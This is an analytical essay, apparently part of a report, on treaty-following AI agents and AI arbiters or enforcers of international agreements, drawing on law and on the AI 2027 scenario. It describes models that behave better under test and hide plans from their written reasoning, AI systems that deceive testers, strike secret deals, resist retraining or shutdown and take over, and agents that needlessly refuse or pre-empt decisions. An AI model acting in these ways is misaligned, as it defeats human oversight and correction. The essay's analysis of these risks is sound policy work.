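Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. If Country A's treaty is meant to keep advanced chips out of non-member states, "indirectly" probably covers a sale through a distributor. The interpreter must also consider how the parties have applied the text. If they had all allowed small resales to hospitals in Country C for years, that would favour allowing another. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter may consult the negotiating records under Article 32.

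The convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty, so it does not exclude machines. Finding the evidence may be harder than reasoning about it, because negotiating records are often scattered, and Maas and Olasunkanmi note that those for almost all Council of Europe agreements are inaccessible.

Someone could also plant false evidence. The Pravda network, a group of websites and accounts that spreads pro-Russian propaganda, published as many as 10,000 articles a day in 2025, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. A government could flood the internet with claims that everyone tolerates resales of chips. Agents could guard against this by accepting evidence only from an authenticated archive, but the parties would then have to agree on its contents.

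Honest interpreters can also disagree. A judge looks for the best reading of a treaty, while a ministry's lawyer looks for a defensible one that suits the ministry. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored their interests altogether. But if each state's agents favour their own government, Country A's agents might ship chips to Country C while Country B's refuse to, with both sides claiming to follow the treaty. The parties might tolerate this for a few chips for a hospital, but probably not for enough to fill a data centre.

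The parties could instead set up a tribunal of human judges whose rulings all the agents must follow. The judges could answer hypothetical questions before a real case arose, such as whether renting out chips over the internet counts as an indirect transfer. The parties could also define "indirectly" in the treaty, since the Vienna Convention lets them give terms a special meaning.

Giving a tribunal the final say leaves decisions with people, though not necessarily with governments. The World Trade Organization's appeals body took on a much larger role in interpreting trade rules than its founding treaty formally gave it, and governments eventually contested its authority. If a tribunal's rulings took effect through software, a state's AI agents might start refusing a whole category of shipments before any minister had read the judgment.

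### Ways around the agent

A government could still break the treaty even if its agent never did. The official could ask a human colleague to arrange the shipment, use another ministry's agent, or hire a private freight company. A company can't join a treaty, so Country A would have to pass a law requiring companies' agents to follow the treaty too. Maas and Olasunkanmi mainly consider agents that states deploy, and leave open which of those agents the treaty should cover.

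Turning to people is the least worrying of these routes, because the ordinary restraints on human staff would apply again. The more serious risk is that a government turns to an unconstrained AI agent. It could run one in a hidden data centre without inspectors knowing, even if they had approved every agent they knew about.

Some critics doubt that the agents would obey. *Mind The Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) argues that a loop of written reasoning is only "advanced prompt engineering", since the model predicts text and may or may not produce a refusal. Osmond and Jego would rely on access controls, fixed rules about what software can do. For example, the freight service could reject any booking without a valid export licence, whatever the agent had concluded.

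A reasoning loop cannot guarantee that an agent will obey a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi present it as a simple starting point rather than the most reliable design, and they mention adding guardrails through a certified server. But fixed rules cannot settle what a term like "indirectly" means in a case nobody foresaw. A sensible system would probably use access controls for clear cases and the agent's legal judgement for the rest.

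Small error rates also matter at scale. An agent that made 100,000 decisions a year and got 99.9 per cent of them right would still make 100 mistakes. Some would be needless refusals, which can be dangerous too. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target, endangering the soldiers relying on it.

Testing may not reveal these faults. Models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test, and the reasons they write down are not always the ones behind their decisions. Training can make those written reasons less reliable. When researchers penalised models for openly planning to misbehave, the models learned to leave the plans out of their written reasoning. States could ignore the reasons and test agents until everyone was satisfied with their decisions, but they would then struggle to find out why an agent had failed.

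Whoever trains the agent has the most influence over it. A company's commercial interests or a government's hidden instructions could shape how it interprets the treaty. The parties could publish the instructions, but each would have to prove that its agents used them. If a country bought its agents from a rival, they might interpret the treaty in the rival's favour or refuse lawful orders during a crisis.

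Developers replace their models often, while treaties are meant to last for decades. If Country A locked an approved model against changes, its agents would fall behind those of states outside the treaty. If it allowed updates, each new version would need approval, and the parties might have to trust older agents or the developer to pass the constraint on to it.

### Surrendering authority or keeping a promise

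The treaty already barred Country A from sending chips to Country C. If its agent refuses a clearly forbidden shipment, the government loses only the ability to do something it had promised not to do. It can still leave the treaty in the usual way, replace the agent, or give the job to a person. The agent therefore limits what the state can do with its own machines, as a restricted chip does, but does not rule on the dispute for everyone.

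Refusal is closer to a surrender of authority when the treaty's meaning is in doubt. Governments normally interpret a treaty for themselves, act on their interpretation and defend it if others complain. A treaty-following agent interprets the text before the government can act through it. A government with a respectable but unusual argument could not act on it through its own agents, even if a court would later have agreed. O'Keefe and colleagues raise a related question about domestic law, asking whether an agent should be designed to stick to the text or also consider the law's purpose. Whoever makes that design choice settles many disputes in advance.

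People also dislike perfect enforcement, even of laws they support. Many treaties work partly because governments overlook small violations by their partners. An agent that refused to ship one replacement chip for a scanner in Country C would obey the treaty more strictly than anyone intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers the harder problem of unjust laws. Letting an AI system choose which laws to follow could make the law less certain and eventually undermine the rule of law, so one possible response is to align these systems with international human rights.

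A treaty could also require agents to act. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention sharing the benefits of AI and even keeping mutual defence commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that commitments made through AI systems can prevent recourse in high-stakes situations and enable extortion and brinkmanship. Governments would have time to argue about an agent's refusal to ship chips, but not about its decision to join a war because a treaty required it.

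Even a simple duty to refuse causes trouble if another party has already broken the treaty. Suppose Country B has been selling chips to Country C for months in violation of the treaty. The Vienna Convention may entitle Country A to suspend its own obligations in response, but someone has to tell A's agents that those obligations are suspended. If the agents accept a minister's word, a minister who wants to cheat can invent a violation. If they wait for a tribunal to rule, Country A must keep to the treaty while Country B profits from breaking it.

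## Agreements that would let an AI system decide

A treaty-following agent restricts only the government that uses it. A stronger design would have one AI system settle disputes for every party to a treaty, or enforce the treaty against them all. No government is publicly known to have proposed this. The main sources on the idea are a fictional scenario, some theoretical arguments, and the law that courts and diplomats developed for human judges and councils.

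### An arbiter or an enforcer

Suppose Country A accuses Country B of training a model above a treaty's compute threshold. If both have promised to obey an AI arbiter, the system examines the records and orders B to close a data centre for six months, but B's officials still have to close it. If the two countries have built an AI enforcer instead, it controls the chips in both countries and stops the data centre without B's officials having to act.

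Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* draws a similar distinction for AI systems that bargain with one another. A central system could check whether a promise is sincere or punish anyone who breaks one. Leskelä thinks a checker would be easier to accept, because the parties would not have to agree on a whole set of laws. If several of them built it together, none could easily bias it in secret.

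The checker would probably have to be far more capable than the systems it judged, which would make it expensive. Even a large advantage might not be enough. Leskelä points out that people still mostly don't understand the nervous system of a worm with 302 neurons. In Gan's game, moving from an open race to a joint pause raises each country's payoff by 1.5, so the two together would gain at most 3.0 from an arbiter that made the pause possible.

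States have let a single outsider decide a dispute before. In 1906 King Alfonso XIII of Spain ruled on the border between Honduras and Nicaragua. Nicaragua began to dispute the ruling in 1912, partly because it thought the king had not given adequate reasons. The International Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 1960. The ruling had been binding throughout, but for almost half a century Nicaragua kept officials on land the king had awarded to Honduras.

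### The treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In both of its endings, the United States and China replace their most powerful AI systems with a new one, Consensus-1, which the old systems design together. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation, and hoped it would not come true.

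In the first ending, a committee of officials and executives votes six to four to keep using an AI that researchers suspect of working against them. That AI builds a successor, Agent-5, which serves it instead of the company. By 2029 both countries have enormous automated arsenals. The two AIs propose that they both be replaced by Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The two countries replace their chips under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

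In the second ending, the committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain eventually builds Safer-4, which actually serves the Americans who control it. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is not loyal to China and secretly offers Safer-4 a deal to divide the resources of space. The two systems write a public peace treaty to hide the deal.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the American AI serves | An earlier AI | American leaders |
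| Whom the Chinese AI serves | Itself | Itself |
| What Washington knows | The public treaty | The public treaty and the secret deal |
| What Beijing knows | The public treaty | The public treaty |
| What Consensus-1 enforces | The interests of both AIs | The secret deal |
| Outcome | Almost everyone dies | The United States prospers; China's government falls in a coup |

Enforcement works in both endings. The treaty still fails its human signatories because they cannot check what Consensus-1 will enforce. Their inspectors can count chips, but Consensus-1's goals come from systems that at least one side does not understand.

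Before the second deal, American diplomats offer the Chinese a set of tests for DeepCent-2. The Chinese use older models to build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests ran.

Joint design is supposed to prevent this kind of deception. If two independent teams each had a 70 per cent chance of finding a hidden instruction, both would miss it only 9 per cent of the time. But if both teams relied on AIs that had agreed to hide the instruction, having a second team would not improve the chance of finding it.

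The most original part of the scenario is the replacement. Neither country has to trust the other to keep its word, because a government that broke the deal partway through would have to fight some of its own machines. If each country started with 100 units of computing power and had converted 30, a government that broke the deal would keep 70 units and face 130 (its own 30 converted units and all 100 of its rival's).

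This protects the weaker side less well. In the second ending, the United States has about five times DeepCent's computing power. If computing power were all that mattered, a country with 500 units facing one with 100 could still break the deal and come out ahead until it had converted 40 per cent of its chips. At that point, its 300 unconverted units would face the 200 it had converted plus its rival's 100. The weaker country would have to trust its rival through the early months.

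This scenario assumes that AIs can deceive the people who test them and make deals in secret. Readers can reasonably doubt this, but if honest engineers built Consensus-1 and made a mistake that nobody could detect, the signatories would be just as unable to correct it.

Some of the people behind the scenario have since recommended a milder agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's co-authors, and others wanted the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no single global regulator. The plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

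Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that checking compliance cannot give a state a reason to stay in the deal as leaders and the balance of power change. Consensus-1 avoids that problem by taking away the choice to leave, but that would also make a mistake in Consensus-1 very dangerous.

### How rules could outlast their authors

If such a system worked, its rules might last for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This is a theoretical argument about what would be technically feasible, and not a forecast. It has three steps:

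1. **Preserving the rules.** Computers can store a detailed description of an institution's goals and correct errors by comparing copies. The description can include digital minds that understand the goals, so that someone can put new questions to them later.
2. **Carrying them out.** AI systems that share the goals run the institution and check one another. If one begins to drift, the others can restore it from an earlier copy.
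3. **Defending the institution.** Most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it enough force to defeat any challenger.

Human institutions change partly because leaders die, officials reinterpret their orders, and rebels or foreign armies overthrow them. If these dangers together gave an institution a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, it would last a century on average and have about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for a thousand years. For even odds of surviving a million years, the annual risk would have to be below about 0.7 in a million. The argument therefore holds only if AI removes almost every ordinary cause of change.

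The second step assumes that people can make AI systems pursue the goals they intend, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. The third assumes that the great powers agree on the goals. If either assumption fails, the institution might still last, but with goals that nobody chose, as in the first ending of *AI 2027*. The same reliability could also make caution easier, since founders could give the institution an end date and expect it to stop then.

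### Whether a state may promise to obey

International law lets states promise one another almost anything. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, such as the ban on genocide, but a promise to obey an AI system's rulings about computer chips would not conflict with one. The Hague Convention of 1907 describes arbitration as the settlement of disputes between states by "judges of their own choice". Its drafters had people in mind, but states could agree in a new treaty to use a machine. They would be wise to require it to give reasons for its rulings, because the International Law Commission's model rules of 1958 let a state challenge an arbitrator's ruling that gives none.

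A state might also argue that its consent was defective. Article 48 of the Vienna Convention covers a mistake about a fact that was essential to the state's consent, unless the state helped to cause the mistake or had reason to suspect it. In the first ending of *AI 2027*, both governments are mistaken about Consensus-1's goals. The United States would have a weak case because its own researchers had warned the committee about the AI's loyalty.

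In the second ending, China could allege fraud under Article 49, because Washington knew about the secret deal. It might even compare DeepCent-2 to a bribed diplomat, which Article 50 covers. Even if a court agreed with China on every point, it might be unable to make Consensus-1 give up control.

Constitutions set tighter limits. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in June 2009 on the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the European Union more powers. The court allowed the treaty but held up ratification until the German parliament had a stronger role in later EU decisions. It also ruled that Germany cannot authorize an outside body to extend that body's own powers. Parliament must keep a substantial say over subjects such as criminal law, the use of force, and taxing and spending. Under the present constitution, Germany cannot give up its existence as a sovereign state, even by amendment.

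By that reasoning, Germany could probably accept an AI arbiter that applied a compute threshold fixed in a treaty, but probably not one that could change the threshold or take on new subjects without parliament's approval. An AI enforcer that commanded German weapons would be even harder to accept, because parliament must approve armed deployments abroad. German law also allows the country to transfer powers to intergovernmental institutions. An AI system is not such an institution, so the parties would probably have to place it inside an organisation run by states.

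American courts have mostly dealt with the problem by denying international decisions direct effect in domestic law. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions that the parties to the Montreal Protocol had made about exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. It said that treating those decisions as law enforceable in American courts would raise serious constitutional questions about who makes American law.

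The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the cases of 51 Mexican prisoners, and the United States had promised in the UN Charter to comply with such rulings. The Supreme Court held that the promise did not make the ruling enforceable in American courts without further legislation. Texas executed one of the prisoners, José Medellín, that August, although the United States still had a duty under international law to review his case.

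Legal scholars disagree about how worrying it is to delegate authority to international bodies. Curtis Bradley argued in 2003 that courts should presume that these bodies' decisions need further domestic action before they become American law. Edward Swaine, more favourable to delegation, argued in 2004 that sharing authority with such bodies can serve the Constitution's aim of dispersing power. Both were writing about institutions whose decisions reach Americans through officials and courts. An AI enforcer inside the chips would need neither officials nor courts, so Congress and judges would lose the chance they now have to refuse to give a decision effect.

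Responsibility for harm would also be hard to assign. Suppose an AI enforcement system run by the United States and China wrongly shuts down a hospital's servers in Peru, which never joined the treaty. If the law attributes the system's act to both countries, Peru can hold either of them responsible. If they have created an organisation to run the system, Peru may have to pursue the organisation first, although states may not use an organisation to evade their own duties. Either way, Peru might not be able to identify a person who decided to shut down the servers.

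### When every party wants to stop

A promise to obey an AI arbiter and a system that nobody can switch off may look identical in the text of a treaty. If a government later changes its mind, it can break the promise, but it cannot stop the system.

| What happens | AI arbiter | AI enforcer that controls most chips and weapons |
|---|---|---|
| One government rejects a ruling | It breaks the treaty, and others may retaliate | The system overrides it |
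| One government withdraws | Its duties end after any notice period | Its withdrawal works only if the system recognises it |
| The system has a fault | The parties can ignore or replace it | The system may resist repair |
| All the parties want to end the treaty | They end it | They still need the system to let them |

The last row differs most from ordinary treaties, which the parties can end at any time if they all agree. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 would keep enforcing the deal despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Even if the American president and the Chinese leader jointly asked it to stop, it would refuse.

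Designers could add an off switch, but they would have to decide who controls it. If either government can use it alone, the commitment lasts only as long as both want to keep it. If both must agree, a government that benefits from a faulty ruling can refuse. An expiry date avoids this choice, because the system stops unless both governments renew it, but each could then threaten to let it lapse. This would make the agreement less binding but give the governments a way to recover from mistakes, which seems a good trade-off given how little anyone can verify about an advanced AI's goals.

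### The case for an AI judge, and against it

Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that judges at the International Court of Justice voted for their home countries about 90 per cent of the time. An AI arbiter would have no home country, and auditors could test it for national bias by swapping the countries' names in a case. But the test would only find biases that someone thought to look for, and *WARBENCH* found that existing models treat military scenarios differently depending on the region.

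An AI arbiter would also be quick. Cases at the International Court of Justice often take years, while an AI system might read a data centre's records in an hour. That speed would matter in a dispute over a training run that could finish within weeks. Country B would still have to carry out the ruling, though, and could spend months arguing about whether to close its data centre.

The strongest argument for an enforcer is that it would bind a government's successors as well as the government that signed, which no ordinary promise can do. But Leskelä warns that reliable commitments also make threats more effective. If a country could bind its machines to attack unless its neighbour paid, the neighbour would know that pleading was useless.

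The first objection is that an AI system is hard to hold accountable. Voters can remove a minister who accepts a bad ruling, and states can decline to reappoint a judge, but neither can usefully punish a model, and its designers may have left by the time it makes a serious mistake. The false debts in Australia at least ended when a court and public pressure forced officials to act.

An AI enforcer could also preserve mistakes that people would otherwise correct. If a machine had permanently enforced the Acheson-Lilienthal report's assumption that nuclear fuel could be "denatured", or made unsuitable for weapons, it would have kept approving fuel that someone could turn into a bomb.

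Unfair bargains could last as long as factual errors. In a discussion of the follow-up scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, Consensus-1 limits one AI to 25 per cent of the resources in space and another to 50 per cent, leaving people to share the remaining quarter. It sends robotic police after anyone who takes more. If people's descendants thought a quarter was too little, they would have nobody to negotiate with.

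Whoever designs the system would hold lasting power over everyone it governs. Joint design protects the designers from one another, but it protects other countries much less. If the United States and China built an arbiter together, it might be fair between them and still favour both over a country that took no part, such as Kenya.

### The argument over handing authority to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should give to AI, although not about treaties. Mills (2026) described a view inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

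Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February he told the *New York Times* that where lives depend on a decision, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often spoken in favour of human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

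Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was "absurd to suggest that I do". According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

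Executives at other companies had already spoken against giving up control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, who leads a strategy team at OpenAI, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it. Ball also writes for an OpenAI blog, and his *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) states that the blog's posts give only their authors' views.

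Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei and Altman both say that people should remain in control, so their stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests.

In his reply, Amodei distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), gives Amodei's examples of tasks: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. Amodei thinks greater autonomy is clearly desirable in many such cases, but that it may make sense to slow or stop some uses, including AI that develops more powerful AI by itself.

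An AI treaty arbiter would be hard to place on either side of that line. Calculating how much computation a training run used is a task, while ordering a country to close a data centre is much closer to governing. One system could do both within a second, and the treaty would have to distinguish between them.

Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. An arbiter that advised on export licences might be compatible with his position if people remained responsible for the result, but Consensus-1 would not be, because it commands weapons.

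He told the scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. The Holy See belongs to the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons, so a pope could one day have to decide whether to sign an agreement of this kind.
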